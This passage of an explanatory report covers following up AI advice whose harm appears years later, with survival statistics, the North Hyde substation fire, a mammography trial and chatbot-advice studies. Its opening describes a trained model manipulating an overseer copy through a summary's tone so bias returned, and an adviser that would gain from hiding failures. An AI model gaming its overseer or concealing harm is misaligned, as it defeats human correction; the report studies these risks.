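Showing the overseer what happened next can bring the problem back. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The trained model soon learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback, including the simulated kind that Liang and colleagues used for shopping advice. They would rather have overseers judge by foresight and deal with misleading single answers by other means.

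Their objection is to training an adviser on the results of its own actions, so the overseer can still learn from other cases. The overseer can base approval on a long research project if necessary. Engineers could study transformers that failed before anyone used the adviser, write rules based on what they learned about hot evenings, and use those rules to approve or reject recommendations. They could also use a simulated transformer to inform the rules. Using the simulator's result for each recommendation as the reward is riskier, because the adviser would then gain from any damage the simulator leaves out.

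With MONA, developers also give up some good advice, because an adviser can't learn a strategy from its results if the overseer doesn't understand why it works. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. In 2025 they advised developers to rely on better monitoring for now and to reserve MONA for much more capable systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

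### Predicting the next prediction

Turtel and colleagues trained a forecasting model on events that resolved within days or weeks. A model that optimises only for its score soon after answering might respond to a question about something ten years away with whatever answer looks most impressive today. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a way to get honest forecasts about more distant events from such a model.

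In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun suggests replacing one distant question with a chain of nearer ones. In Arun's example, the distant question is who will win an election on November 7.

1. On August 7, the model predicts what it will say on September 7.
2. On September 7, it predicts what it will say on October 7, and the developer scores the August answer against this one.
3. On October 7, it predicts the winner, and the developer scores the September answer.
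4. On November 7, the result arrives, and the developer scores the October answer.

Each answer is scored within about a month. In October the model does best by predicting the true winner. In September it does best by predicting the October answer, which should be an honest forecast, and the same reasoning applies in August. This closely resembles temporal-difference learning, but the purpose is different. Arun hopes that a model that understands the scoring will forecast honestly even before training. The proposal argues from incentives and has not yet reported any experiments on how models behave.

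The developer needs a trustworthy measurement at the end but doesn't need to know the answer in advance. Without that measurement, the answers only have to agree with each other. The model also has to believe that the developer will carry out the later scoring. For a transformer, the final measurement would be a failure record that the adviser can't alter, and someone would have to keep asking the question for as long as the forecast runs.

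Errors can build up along the chain. Suppose the model is slightly biased towards reassuring answers and predicts that its later answers will be too. With some scoring rules, each link then adds a similar amount of bias. If the owner asks every six months for ten years and each of the 20 links lowers the predicted risk by one percentage point, a true risk of 30% becomes a forecast of 10%. Arun notes that the bias can grow exponentially with other scoring rules. Training should reduce the bias, because each biased answer differs from the next one, but a one-point gap is hard to notice among ordinary changes in the forecast. The evaluator can look for the bias by averaging over many transformers. Honest forecasts should rise about as much as they fall, so if the predicted risk rises over time in most chains, the early answers were too reassuring.

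Forecasts also change what people do, which is a more serious problem for advice. If the model predicts that a transformer will fail and the owner reduces the load, the transformer survives and the forecast scores badly. Arun discusses the opposite case, in which AI companies read a forecast that their competitors will rush, and then rush themselves. It would help to ask the model what will happen if the owner follows a stated plan, and to score only the cases where the owner did. But those cases may not be typical, because owners are more likely to abandon a plan when a transformer looks unhealthy.

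Arun also warns against training another system to get favorable forecasts, because that system could learn to tamper with whatever the forecaster is trying to predict. For example, an adviser rewarded whenever the forecaster expects no failure would benefit from making failures harder to record.

### When the delay outlasts the adviser

Some methods keep their guarantees when feedback arrives late, as long as the delay has a limit. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose the best of several customer-service systems when an AI judge scores every case cheaply and people audit a few of them. When audits are delayed, its method still picks the best system with the promised confidence and costs no more. The decision is delayed by at most the longest audit delay, which is a minor inconvenience if audits take a week but could be ten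 years if an audit means waiting that long to see whether a transformer fails.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a similar guarantee for a controller that makes an AI system more cautious after a harmful action and less cautious after a harmless one. The harm in each round lies between 0 and 1. If the controller learns of it at most *D* rounds later, then after *T* rounds

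average harm ≤ target + (*c* + *D* + 1) / *T*

where *c* depends on the controller's settings. The delay adds *D*/*T*, which shrinks as the rounds go on.

With 120 evenings a year and harm that takes up to six years to appear, *D* is 720. The delay adds 1 to the bound after six years, 0.5 after 12 years and 0.1 after 60 years. Average harm can never exceed 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing for the first six years. If the harm takes longer to appear than the system stays in service, the guarantee never becomes useful, and the controller may go out of service without having received any reports of harm.

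An AI adviser may well be replaced before the equipment it gives advice about. If a utility replaces its adviser every two years and the first transformer failures come after six, the adviser whose recommendations caused them will no longer be in use. The failures can still help the utility choose or train a later adviser, but only if someone has recorded which transformers the old adviser's recommendations were applied to.

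## Following up advice after it is in use

A utility has to plan its follow-up early, while some substations are still working without the adviser. By the time of the first failure, every substation may have used it, which leaves nothing to compare them with.

### Setting up the comparison

The follow-up needs a record of each recommendation, whether the operator followed it and, if not, what the operator did instead. Anderson and colleagues point out that chatbot developers rarely observe whether a conversation changed what the user did next. The operator's actions are easier to observe in a control room, where the switching log records them.

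Follow-up also needs, for comparison, substations that don't take the advice, because transformers also fail without any advice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes the same point about slow harms from AI in general. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, their use of it may be a cause of the isolation or a response to it, and the order of events doesn't settle which.

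The fairest comparison comes from choosing at random which substations get the adviser. The choice should cover whole substations rather than individual transformers, because advice that reduces the load on one transformer often increases it on a neighbour. The comparison should also include every substation in both groups, even if some operators ignore the adviser. Operators are probably more willing to follow risky advice on equipment that looks healthy, so comparing only those who follow it with everyone else could make the advice look safer than it is.

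A utility that wants the adviser everywhere can introduce it in stages, in random order, and use the sites still waiting as the comparison. Medical researchers call this a *stepped-wedge trial*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, mentions one in stroke care. The design works well for effects that appear quickly. But if 100 substations switch over in four years and the first transformers fail after six, no substations are left for comparison. Some substations therefore have to wait much longer, perhaps ten years, though they could still use the adviser for everything except the hot evenings.

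The evaluator should also write down in advance what counts as harm and when to count it. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop when the results look good. The timing matters as much as the choice of measure. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 American adults a chatbot, some versions of which were designed to help them prepare for a medical appointment. People who used those versions were more likely to feel prepared, but they answered the survey right after the conversation, so their answers can't show whether the appointment went any better.

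The same plan should list any subgroups to be analysed. Li and colleagues note that an average can hide harm to one group, but searching through subgroups can produce unreliable findings. For the hot evenings, transformers with ordinary paper insulation are an obvious subgroup to name at the start.

### Why the newest advice looks safest

Suppose an adviser puts 40 more transformers on the evening routine each year. None fails in its first five years on the routine, and then 4% of each year's group fail in each of the next five years, so the ten-year risk is 20%. After seven years, 280 transformers are on the routine and about five have failed, or 1.7%. An older adviser's transformers have all been on their routine for ten years, and 10% have failed. A simple count therefore makes the new advice look nearly six times safer, even though its ten-year risk is twice as high.

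The count is misleading because most of the 280 transformers haven't had time to fail. A case is *censored* if its outcome hasn't occurred when someone analyses the data. The analyst knows only that a censored transformer will last longer than it has so far. Leaving out censored cases would also be wrong, because only the failures would remain.

The solution is to count each transformer only for the time it was observed. In the example, 80 transformers have completed a sixth year or failed during it, and 4% of them failed. About 38 went on to a seventh year that is now over, and 4.2% of those failed. The chance of surviving both years is 0.96 × 0.958, or 0.92, so the seven-year risk is 8%, which is correct. The data don't cover years eight to ten, so estimating the risk for those years requires an assumption about how the failure rate will change.

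Real records are messier. In *Prediction of remaining life of power transformers*, Hong, Meeker and McCalley (2009) analysed 710 transformers belonging to one American energy company. Only 62 had failed by March 2008, so 648 were censored. The company's records also began in 1980, so transformers that had failed before then were missing. One installed in 1950 was in the data only because it had already lasted 30 years. Ignoring this *truncation* makes old equipment look more durable than it is. Hong and colleagues corrected for it by calculating how likely each old transformer was to reach its later age, given that it was still working in 1980. Even so, one manufacturer's transformers, nearly all from before 1980, appeared to become more reliable with age. Hong and colleagues left that group out when fitting their model, because engineers know that transformers become less reliable as their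 insulation ages.

A utility that starts keeping records three years after adopting an adviser creates the same gap, because its records leave out any transformer that failed in those three years.

Hong and colleagues also treated seven transformer failures in the first five years of service as censored, because they attributed these failures to manufacturing defects. That made sense for predicting how transformers age, but it would be risky when following up advice, because an early failure that looks like a defect could be the first sign of harm.

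All these methods assume that the reason a case is no longer followed is unrelated to its risk. Transformer owners often break this assumption by retiring a unit after a bad oil test. CIGRE's *Analysis of AC Transformer Reliability*, a survey by an international association of grid engineers, counted 1,916 retirements and 1,204 major failures. If following the advice wears transformers out and owners retire them before they fail, a count of failures will miss much of the harm. The outcome chosen in advance should therefore include retirements due to worn insulation as well as failures.

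### How many failures a follow-up needs

The *hazard ratio* is the failure rate in one group divided by the failure rate in a comparison group, counting only units that are still working. If 0.45% of the transformers on the routine fail each year and 0.30% of the others do, the hazard ratio is 1.5. This differs from the ratio of total failures. If the hazard ratio stayed at 1.5, then by the time 60% of the comparison group had failed, 75% of the other group would have failed, which is only 1.25 times as many.

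The statistician David Schoenfeld published the usual formula for the size of such a study in 1983. For two equal groups, Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* gives it as

failures needed = 4 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio the evaluator wants to detect. *z*₁ is 1.96 if the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a hazard ratio of 1.5, that comes to 4 × 7.85 / 0.164, or 191 failures.

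The formula gives the number of failures needed, not the number of transformers, so the wait depends on how often transformers fail. If an average of 0.5% fail each year, observing 191 failures takes about 38,000 transformer-years, or about 38 years for a fleet of 1,000.

That rate was an assumption, and the published one is lower. CIGRE's 1,204 major failures came from more than 425,000 transformer-years, which is about 0.28% a year. At that rate, the wait for a fleet of 1,000 becomes 67 years. If 0.28% is the rate without the advice, the extra failures that the advice causes would shorten the wait to 54 years. *Development and Results of a Worldwide Transformer Reliability Survey* describes CIGRE's previous survey, which found 964 major failures in 167,459 transformer-years, or about 0.58% a year. The two surveys may have covered transformers of different ages, so the comparison is rough.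 But if the failure rate really has halved, detecting bad advice this way now takes about twice as long.

| Hazard ratio to detect | Failures needed | Wait for a fleet of 1,000 at 0.28% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 945 | 334 years |
| 1.5 | 191 | 67 years |
| 2 | 66 | 23 years |
| 3 | 27 | 10 years |

These figures are best cases. If operators at only 60% of the substations with the adviser follow it, a true hazard ratio of 1.5 shrinks to about 1.3 across the group, and the number of failures needed rises from 191 to 457. Unequal groups also raise the number needed. CBU statistics Wiki's *Survival analysis sample size calculations* gives the general form of the formula, which replaces the 4 with 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is one group's share of the total. With a tenth of the transformers on the routine, the evaluator needs 531 failures rather than 191.

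Orué, Dinart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* that Schoenfeld's formula also assumes a constant hazard ratio. The ratio probably won't be constant for failures caused by wear, because both groups fail at much the same rate in the first few years. Those early failures dilute the difference that appears later. The main comparison could start in year five, provided the evaluator writes that into the plan before seeing the results.

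### Shortening the wait

Utilities can pool their records. CIGRE's survey covered 66 utilities in 27 countries, and 66 fleets of 1,000 transformers would produce 191 failures in about a year. The survey included six times that many failures. If it had also recorded which transformers a given piece of advice was applied to, it could have detected a hazard ratio of 1.5 even if the advice was applied to only about 4% of them. EPRI also keeps a pooled database and has begun using it to estimate failure rates for particular groups of transformers.

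Pooling records provides more failures to study but doesn't make the harm appear sooner. If the hot evenings take six years to destroy a transformer, the first year of pooled records will contain plenty of failures but no sign of this harm.

Counting only the relevant failures can shorten the wait more than one might expect. Suppose worn insulation causes a fifth of all failures and the advice triples the rate of those failures. The overall hazard ratio is then 0.8 + 0.6, or 1.4, and detecting it takes 278 failures. Among insulation failures alone the ratio is 3, so 27 are enough. The evaluator would have those after about 80 failures of all kinds, which cuts the wait by 70%. CIGRE's results support a narrower count. Major failures overall rose only slowly with age, while those that left a transformer fit only for scrap rose clearly, especially after 20 years. However, someone has to establish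 why each transformer failed, preferably without knowing whether it was on the routine.

Measuring wear instead of waiting for failures reduces the amount of follow-up needed the most. In a transformer whose paper is halfway through its life, five winters of the routine would lower the degree of polymerisation at the hot spot from about 343 to 314. If this value varies between similar transformers with a standard deviation of 60, about 70 transformers in each group are enough to detect the difference. This requires 700 transformer-years of follow-up, compared with 67,000 when waiting for failures. However, the paper at the hot spot is hard to reach, and like any surrogate, this measurement misses harm that occurs in other ways.

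### People who took a chatbot's advice

Following people up is quicker, although few studies have lasted more than a month. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight, the chatbot advised them about their health, career or relationships, and in the ninth it discussed their hobbies. To encourage people to return, the researchers paid a higher hourly rate for a second survey two to three weeks later, which about 95% completed.

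Of the participants who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. More than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. Just after the conversation, the personal-problem group's well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's, but the difference had disappeared by the second survey.

People who followed the personal advice felt better than those who didn't, but the same gap appeared in the hobby group. The gap may reflect the kind of person who acts on suggestions, or who says so in a survey. Without the hobby group, the researchers could easily have credited the personal advice with an improvement it didn't cause.

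The study followed people for at most a few weeks after one conversation and relied on their own accounts of what they did. A filter also replaced potentially harmful replies, which would otherwise have reached 22 people, so the results apply to a safer adviser than the ordinary chatbot. Rare harm would have been hard to detect even without the filter. In every group, 6% to 8% of people had markedly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the second survey. With about 240 people in the hobby group, the study could reliably detect a rise from 7% to 12%, but not a rise from 7% to 9%.

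*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly varied whether people used text or voice, and the kind of conversation they had. Neither made a significant difference to outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness could have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. The study couldn't compare using a chatbot with not using one, because everyone in it used one, and it was too short to detect a dependence that takes a year to develop.

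A year-long follow-up can lose most of its participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and invited them back about a year later. Only 439 returned. The researchers corrected statistically for the kinds of people who drop out, but such corrections depend on assumptions about those who left. If 10% of the returners in a study like this had been seriously harmed, the share of the whole group harmed could be anywhere from 4% to 67%, depending on how many of the other 743 were harmed.

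### Cancers that appear between screenings

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening comes closest to a proper follow-up of a late outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and marked suspicious areas.

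In the early results, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do. But finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that the system misses fewer dangerous ones. The main outcome in the protocol was therefore a later one, *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years.

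ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the other. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI "non-inferior" if the data ruled out an increase of 20% or more, and the interval's upper end of 1.18 is just below that limit.

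This is a useful way to report a follow-up that finds no harm, because readers can see how much harm the data still allow. It also shows how imprecise an estimate based on 175 late events is, even in a trial of more than 100,000 people. If the two groups had had equal rates of interval cancer, the confidence interval would have extended to about 1.34 and the AI would have failed the test. Gommers acknowledged in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was also too small to show that AI reduces interval cancers.

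The trial was not designed to detect some possible harms. Sánchez notes that it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble. It also compared ways of reading mammograms, so it wouldn't show whether radiologists slowly lose skill when they rely on AI. There is some evidence of this from bowel examinations. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. That study had no comparison group, so another change may explain the drop.

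### Estimating the failures still to come

Insurers have long dealt with late harm. A company that sells liability cover this year may receive claims for decades, and it has to set money aside now for claims that are *incurred but not reported*, meaning the harm has happened but nobody has claimed for it yet. The *chain-ladder method*, a common way to estimate these claims, assumes that recent claims will arrive on the same timetable as older ones.

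The same arithmetic applies to advice. In this invented example, three groups of 200 transformers started the evening routine nine, six and three years ago. The table shows how many had failed by each point.

| Started | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years ago | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 years ago | 3 | 12 | *30* |
| 3 years ago | 4 | *16* | *40* |

The numbers in italics are estimates, made by multiplying the failures so far by the growth seen in older groups. Failures in the two older groups combined grew from 5 after three years to 20 after six, a factor of 4. In the oldest group they grew from 8 to 20 between six and nine years, a factor of 2.5. So far 36 transformers have failed, and the method predicts another 54. The nine-year estimates are 10%, 15% and 20% of each group, from oldest to newest, which suggests that the advice is getting more harmful. The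 failures to date, at 10%, 6% and 2%, suggest the opposite only because the newer groups have had less time to fail.

For the newest group, each early failure adds ten to the estimate, so a single chance failure changes it a lot. The method also does not work if no failures appear for a long time, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

Insurers often handle this with the *Bornhuetter–Ferguson method*, which starts from an expected total. Suppose the wear calculation predicts 30 failures in the newest group by year nine. On the old timetable, 90% of failures come after year three, so the owner should expect 27 more, whether the group has had four failures so far or none.

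Hong and colleagues made a more detailed forecast for their energy company. They estimated each surviving transformer's chance of failing in a given period from its current age, then added up these chances to get the expected number of failures. For example, if 30% of one type fail by age 40 and 50% by age 50, a transformer still working at 40 has a 29% chance of failing in the next ten years (0.2/0.7). Their model leaves out load, but a utility that records its advice could make separate forecasts for the transformers on the evening routine and the rest.

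The owner can also check such forecasts against results long before the final count. If the newest group was forecast to have about three failures by now and has had ten, the owner has good reason to suspend the routine, because chance alone would produce ten or more only about one time in 900.

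## Finding out after a failure whether the advice caused it

A forecast of failures covers a whole group of transformers, but the owner of one that burnt wants to know why it failed and whether different advice would have saved it. Investigators faced both questions after a fire at the North Hyde substation closed Heathrow airport in March 2025. The advice in that case was a written rule about wet insulation that nobody had followed.

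### A warning almost seven years before the fire

At 23:21 on 20 March 2025, a fault disconnected one of the three large transformers at North Hyde substation, and the fire brigade received its first call a minute later. A standby transformer took over at once, so no customers lost power. But the fire damaged the neighbouring transformer, and 28 minutes later that tripped too. Because the neighbouring transformer shared a circuit with the standby, the substation lost all its supplies. More than 71,000 homes and businesses lost power, and so did part of Heathrow.

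The official account is the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances supply and demand on Britain's grid. The report traced the fire to a *bushing*, the insulated fitting that carries a high-voltage conductor through the wall of the tank. In July 2018, engineers from National Grid, which owns the transformer, had sampled the oil in its bushings during routine maintenance. One sample had a moisture level in the company's most serious category. Under the company's guidance, such a reading indicated "an imminent fault and that the bushing should be replaced". The transformer should have stayed out of service until someone replaced the bushing or took other precautions. The reading was recorded in the company's computer system, but nobody took either step.

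Several later events might have brought it back to someone's attention:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | National Grid issues a clearer procedure for oil samples but doesn't require staff to check old results |
| October 2021 | It postpones maintenance on the transformer to make room for higher-risk work |
| October 2022 | A problem with the neighbouring transformer prevents the maintenance |
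| From December 2022 | Staff survey the transformer every three months for radio interference and unusual heat, because its maintenance will soon be overdue |
| 2023 | A new policy allows five years between basic maintenance visits instead of four, which moves the due date to March 2024 |
| September 2024 | A defect at another substation prevents the maintenance |
| December 2024 | The last surveys before the fire find nothing of concern |
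| 20 March 2025 | The transformer catches fire, three days before the next surveys are due |

Other signs were reassuring. Oil from the main tank was normal, and National Grid scored the transformer at 12.7 on a scale from 0 to 100 for how close it was to the end of its life. That score leaves out bushings because a utility can replace them separately, so even an accurate score would have given no warning.

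### What the investigators could establish

National Grid hired the testing company Doble to examine the remains. Doble found signs of moisture and electrical arcing inside the bushing with the bad 2018 sample. The other two high-voltage bushings had no arcing damage, and the fault did not appear to have begun in the main tank or the tap-changer. The London Fire Brigade did its own investigation and reached the same conclusion about the cause, which matters because Doble was working for the transformer's owner. The police found no evidence of anything suspicious.

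Even so, NESO calls moisture only the most likely cause, and says the fire did so much damage that greater certainty is unlikely. Ofgem (2025), the British energy regulator, went further when it opened an enforcement investigation that July, calling the root cause a preventable technical fault.

The remaining doubt about moisture does little to weaken the case that the fire was preventable, because a new bushing in 2018 would have removed whatever was wrong with the old one. The case depends mainly on where the fault started, which is the best-supported finding. It is much less clear that the postponed maintenance would have prevented the fire. National Grid told NESO that basic maintenance doesn't include sampling the bushings, so someone would also have had to decide to take a sample while the transformer was off. Continuous monitoring might have detected the arcing, but the company had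 judged that North Hyde didn't meet its criteria for installing it.

One fire also can't show how reliable the warning was. The bushing lasted six years and eight months after a reading that indicated an imminent fault. To learn how often a failure follows such a reading, National Grid would have to follow up every bushing that gave one, including those still working.

Ofgem's investigation concerns whether National Grid met its legal duties, which is a separate question from what started the fire. The case was still open in March 2026, and the regulator's *Investigation into National Grid Electricity Transmission plc and its compliance with obligations* notes that opening it did not mean Ofgem had found a breach.

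To examine whether other substations could have the same problem, Cliteur, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *DNV Independent Asset Audit*, inspected 20 of National Grid's substations and found its maintenance generally good. Where they found potential defects, the company could show that it had responded appropriately. But staff had taken only 67 of 92 bushing samples (73%) on time, compared with 94% of samples from main tanks. Sampling a bushing means switching the transformer off, which is often hard to arrange.

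The auditors also found that work orders raised because of an asset's condition, such as those to replace a wet bushing, had no completion dates, so nobody could measure whether staff finished the work on time. Ofgem's *Independent Asset Audit on critical National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) substation assets* (2026) asked the company to set target dates, explain why staff put off bushing samples, and review its bushing guidance to remove any ambiguity about what to do. National Grid's president, Delahunty (2026), promised quarterly updates, with the first full one in June 2026.

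### Working back from the failure

Suppose the transformer at the invented substation fails after carrying the whole evening load for several winters. An investigator should find out what broke and how before considering the adviser, because one who starts with the adviser will tend to notice evidence that the advice caused the failure.

Each possible cause should leave different traces, and it helps to write them down before anyone opens the tank.

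| Possible cause | What it should leave behind |
|---|---|
| Hot evenings | Paper that is far more brittle near the hot spot than in cooler parts of the winding |
| Moisture | High readings in earlier oil samples, and badly aged paper even in cooler places |
| Manufacturing defect | Damage that starts at one joint or gap, with sound paper around it, and perhaps similar faults in units of the same design |
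| Severe short circuit nearby | Displaced windings, and a recorded current large enough to move even sound ones |
| Bushing failure | Damage that starts at the bushing |

A failure can have two necessary causes. If brittle paper cracked during a short circuit that sound paper would have survived, preventing either the brittleness or the short circuit would have prevented that day's failure, so it makes no sense to ask which was the real cause.

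The investigator then rebuilds the transformer's load and temperature history from switching logs, load records and weather data, and runs the wear calculation on it. Suppose the operator followed the advice on 120 evenings in each of six winters, 720 in all. With upgraded paper, each evening used about 19 equivalent hours, for a total of 7.6% of the insulation's life. With ordinary paper, each used about 110, for a total of 45%. The advice is a plausible cause of the failure if the paper was ordinary, but a weak one if it was upgraded. The investigator therefore needs to know which paper the manufacturer used, which may be recorded in a purchase file from decades ago.

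A calculated history can be wrong if its inputs are wrong, so the next step is to check it against the paper. If the calculation predicts that the hot spot's paper has lost most of its strength, but samples from that area are still strong, either the history or the suspected cause is wrong. The paper can also be compared with paper from the other transformer in the substation, which stood in the same weather and may be the same age, but carried less load every winter evening because of the advice. If its paper is just as brittle, the hot evenings are probably not the explanation.

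Finally, the investigator asks what would have happened under a specific alternative to the advice, such as paying the power station near the city to generate more on the same evenings. Suppose the investigator simulates the transformer 100 times, with different plausible values for the moisture, the hot-spot temperature and the strength of the paper. In 70 runs, the transformer fails during the same short circuit as the real one. The investigator discards the other 30, because the real transformer failed. When the investigator repeats the 70 runs with the power station generating more, the transformer survives in 50. On this evidence, the chance that the real transformer would have survived without the heavy evening load is 50/70, or about 71%. That figure depends on the simulator and the choice of plausible values, so the investigator needs to test it with a second set of assumptions.

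Even if the load caused the failure, the advice may not have. Operators who ran the transformer hot on winter evenings before they had an adviser might have kept doing so without it. The investigator has to compare the switching logs from before and after the adviser arrived, or look at what operators did on evenings when it was unavailable. It also matters whether operators followed the recommendation exactly, because one who kept the load on for seven hours when the adviser recommended four caused much of the damage independently of the advice.

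Knowing the outcome makes early warnings look more obvious than they were. To guard against this, the investigator can give another engineer the failed transformer's records up to the day before it failed, mixed with similar records from transformers that didn't fail, and ask which ones look dangerous. If the engineer can't pick out the transformer that failed, it is hard to argue that its operator should have.

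### What a fire destroys

A transformer fire destroys much of the evidence that these comparisons need. The oil burns or mixes with firefighters' water and foam, so a sample taken afterwards is poor evidence of how wet the insulation was before. Heat from the fire breaks the same cellulose chains as years of hot evenings, so scorched paper with a very low degree of polymerisation could have been sound on the morning of the fire. Arcing also melts the copper where the fault began, which is the part the investigator most wants to examine.

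Evidence stored away from the failed equipment survives. At North Hyde, it included the 2018 oil sample, the maintenance records and the electrical recordings, which showed that the fault was on the high-voltage side of the transformer. Investigators also compared the failed bushing with the two that had no arcing damage. In the invented case, an investigator could likewise examine other transformers on the evening routine that are still intact.

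Failures often have no clear cause. In *Analysis of Transformer Failures* (2003), William Bartley, an engineer at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, listed 94 failures of large transformers between 1997 and 2001. The losses came to more than $280 million, so insurers had a strong interest in explaining them, but the cause of 15 failures (16%) remained unknown. Bartley classed another 24 as "insulation failure", which describes what broke but not why it had weakened. He attributed only five to overloading, a category he kept for cases where investigators could establish a sustained load above the transformer's rating. If the owner has no load records, a transformer worn out by hot evenings would therefore probably count as an insulation failure or an unknown.

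Bartley's figures are old and come from insurance claims, so they may not represent today's failures. But any survey that counts overloading only when it is proven will tend to undercount it, and someone defending the adviser could cite the low count as evidence that heavy loading rarely does harm.

### The share of failures due to the advice

When the wreck can't settle the matter, the failure rates of similar transformers can give a probability. The *attributable fraction* is the share of failures among the exposed that would not have happened by then without the exposure. While failures are still rare, it is

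attributable fraction ≈ (HR − 1) / HR

where HR is the hazard ratio. With the earlier failure rates of 0.45% a year on the evening routine and 0.30% without it, HR is 1.5. Among 1,000 transformers on the routine, about 45 fail in ten years, when about 30 would have failed anyway. The extra 15 are a third of the 45, and the formula gives the same answer, 0.5/1.5. But the failure rates contain no information about which 15 they were, so the owner can't use them to pin any one failure on the advice.

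The formula depends on a fair comparison. If operators mostly used the routine on older transformers, age caused some of the extra failures. The formula also depends on an accurate hazard ratio. A study of two equal groups that observed 191 failures in total and found a ratio of 1.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 1.13 to 1.99, so the attributable fraction could be anything from 11% to 50%.

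Over a long period, the formula and the definition give different answers. If the hazard ratio stays at 1.5 until 75% of the transformers on the routine and 60% of the others have failed, 15 of every 75 failures on the routine are extra, or 20%, but the formula still gives 33%. Once every transformer in both groups has failed, there are no extra failures, even if the advice made many of them fail sooner.

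The fraction also measures only the net effect. If the advice prevented five of the 30 ordinary failures and caused 20 new ones, the total would still be 45 and the fraction would still be a third, but the advice would have caused 20 of the 45 failures, or 44%.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a deeper objection in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988). The attributable fraction can understate the chance that an exposure contributed to a case. An exposure can contribute by making a case occur sooner than it otherwise would have, and the fraction leaves that case out once the later date has passed.

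Suppose that without the advice, 100 transformers would fail, ten a year from year 11 to year 20. With the advice, each fails two years earlier, so the failures run from year 9 to year 18. By the end of year 14, 60 have failed instead of 40. The attributable fraction is 20/60, or a third, but the advice brought forward all 60 failures.

The failure counts can't rule out a different explanation. The advice might have had no effect on 80 of the transformers and shortened the lives of the other 20 by ten years each. Those 20 would have failed in years 19 and 20 but failed in years 9 and 10 instead. This produces the same number of failures each year, but the advice would have caused only 20 of the 60 failures by the end of year 14. The data are therefore compatible with a probability of causation anywhere from a third to certainty, and only knowledge of the mechanism can narrow the range.

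For worn insulation, the first version is closer to the truth, because every hot evening ages the paper of every transformer on the routine. A third is then better treated as a minimum. This doesn't make the owner's loss any larger, since a transformer that fails two years early has cost its owner two years of service, and its owner would have had to replace it soon anyway. (A hazard ratio of 2 gives a fraction of one half, which some courts have treated as the point where causation becomes more likely than not, so the understatement can also affect a legal claim.)

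A few days spent finding out how a transformer failed can improve the estimate for that transformer more than years of additional failure data. In the earlier example, where the advice triples only the failures from worn insulation, the overall hazard ratio is 1.4, so the attributable fraction is 29% before anyone opens the tank. If the investigator finds that the insulation wore out, the relevant ratio is 3 and the fraction rises to 67%, but if a bushing failed, the fraction drops to zero.

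### Bromide in place of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a medical case in which the physical evidence was excellent but the record of the advice was missing. A 60-year-old man with no history of psychiatric illness came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was increasingly paranoid and hallucinating, and after he tried to leave, the hospital held him for psychiatric care.

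His blood tests appeared to show far too much chloride, which can happen when bromide interferes with the measurement. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, when the normal range goes up to about 7. As he recovered, he said he had read about the harms of table salt and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He said he had consulted ChatGPT and then spent three months using sodium bromide, bought online, in place of salt.

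The doctors could be confident that bromide had made the patient ill. His bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range, his symptoms fitted, and he improved with treatment. They had much weaker evidence about the chatbot's advice because they never saw the conversation. They couldn't tell whether the chatbot had recommended bromide for food, mentioned it as a substitute for another purpose, such as cleaning, or included a warning that he ignored.

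The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride. It included bromide in its answer and mentioned that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. This shows that ChatGPT could give such an answer, but it doesn't establish what the patient read, since answers depend on the wording of the question, the version of the model and chance. Even with the log of his conversation, the doctors would have needed to consider whether a man so determined to avoid chloride would have found bromide another way.

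### Finding the faulty step in an AI agent's record

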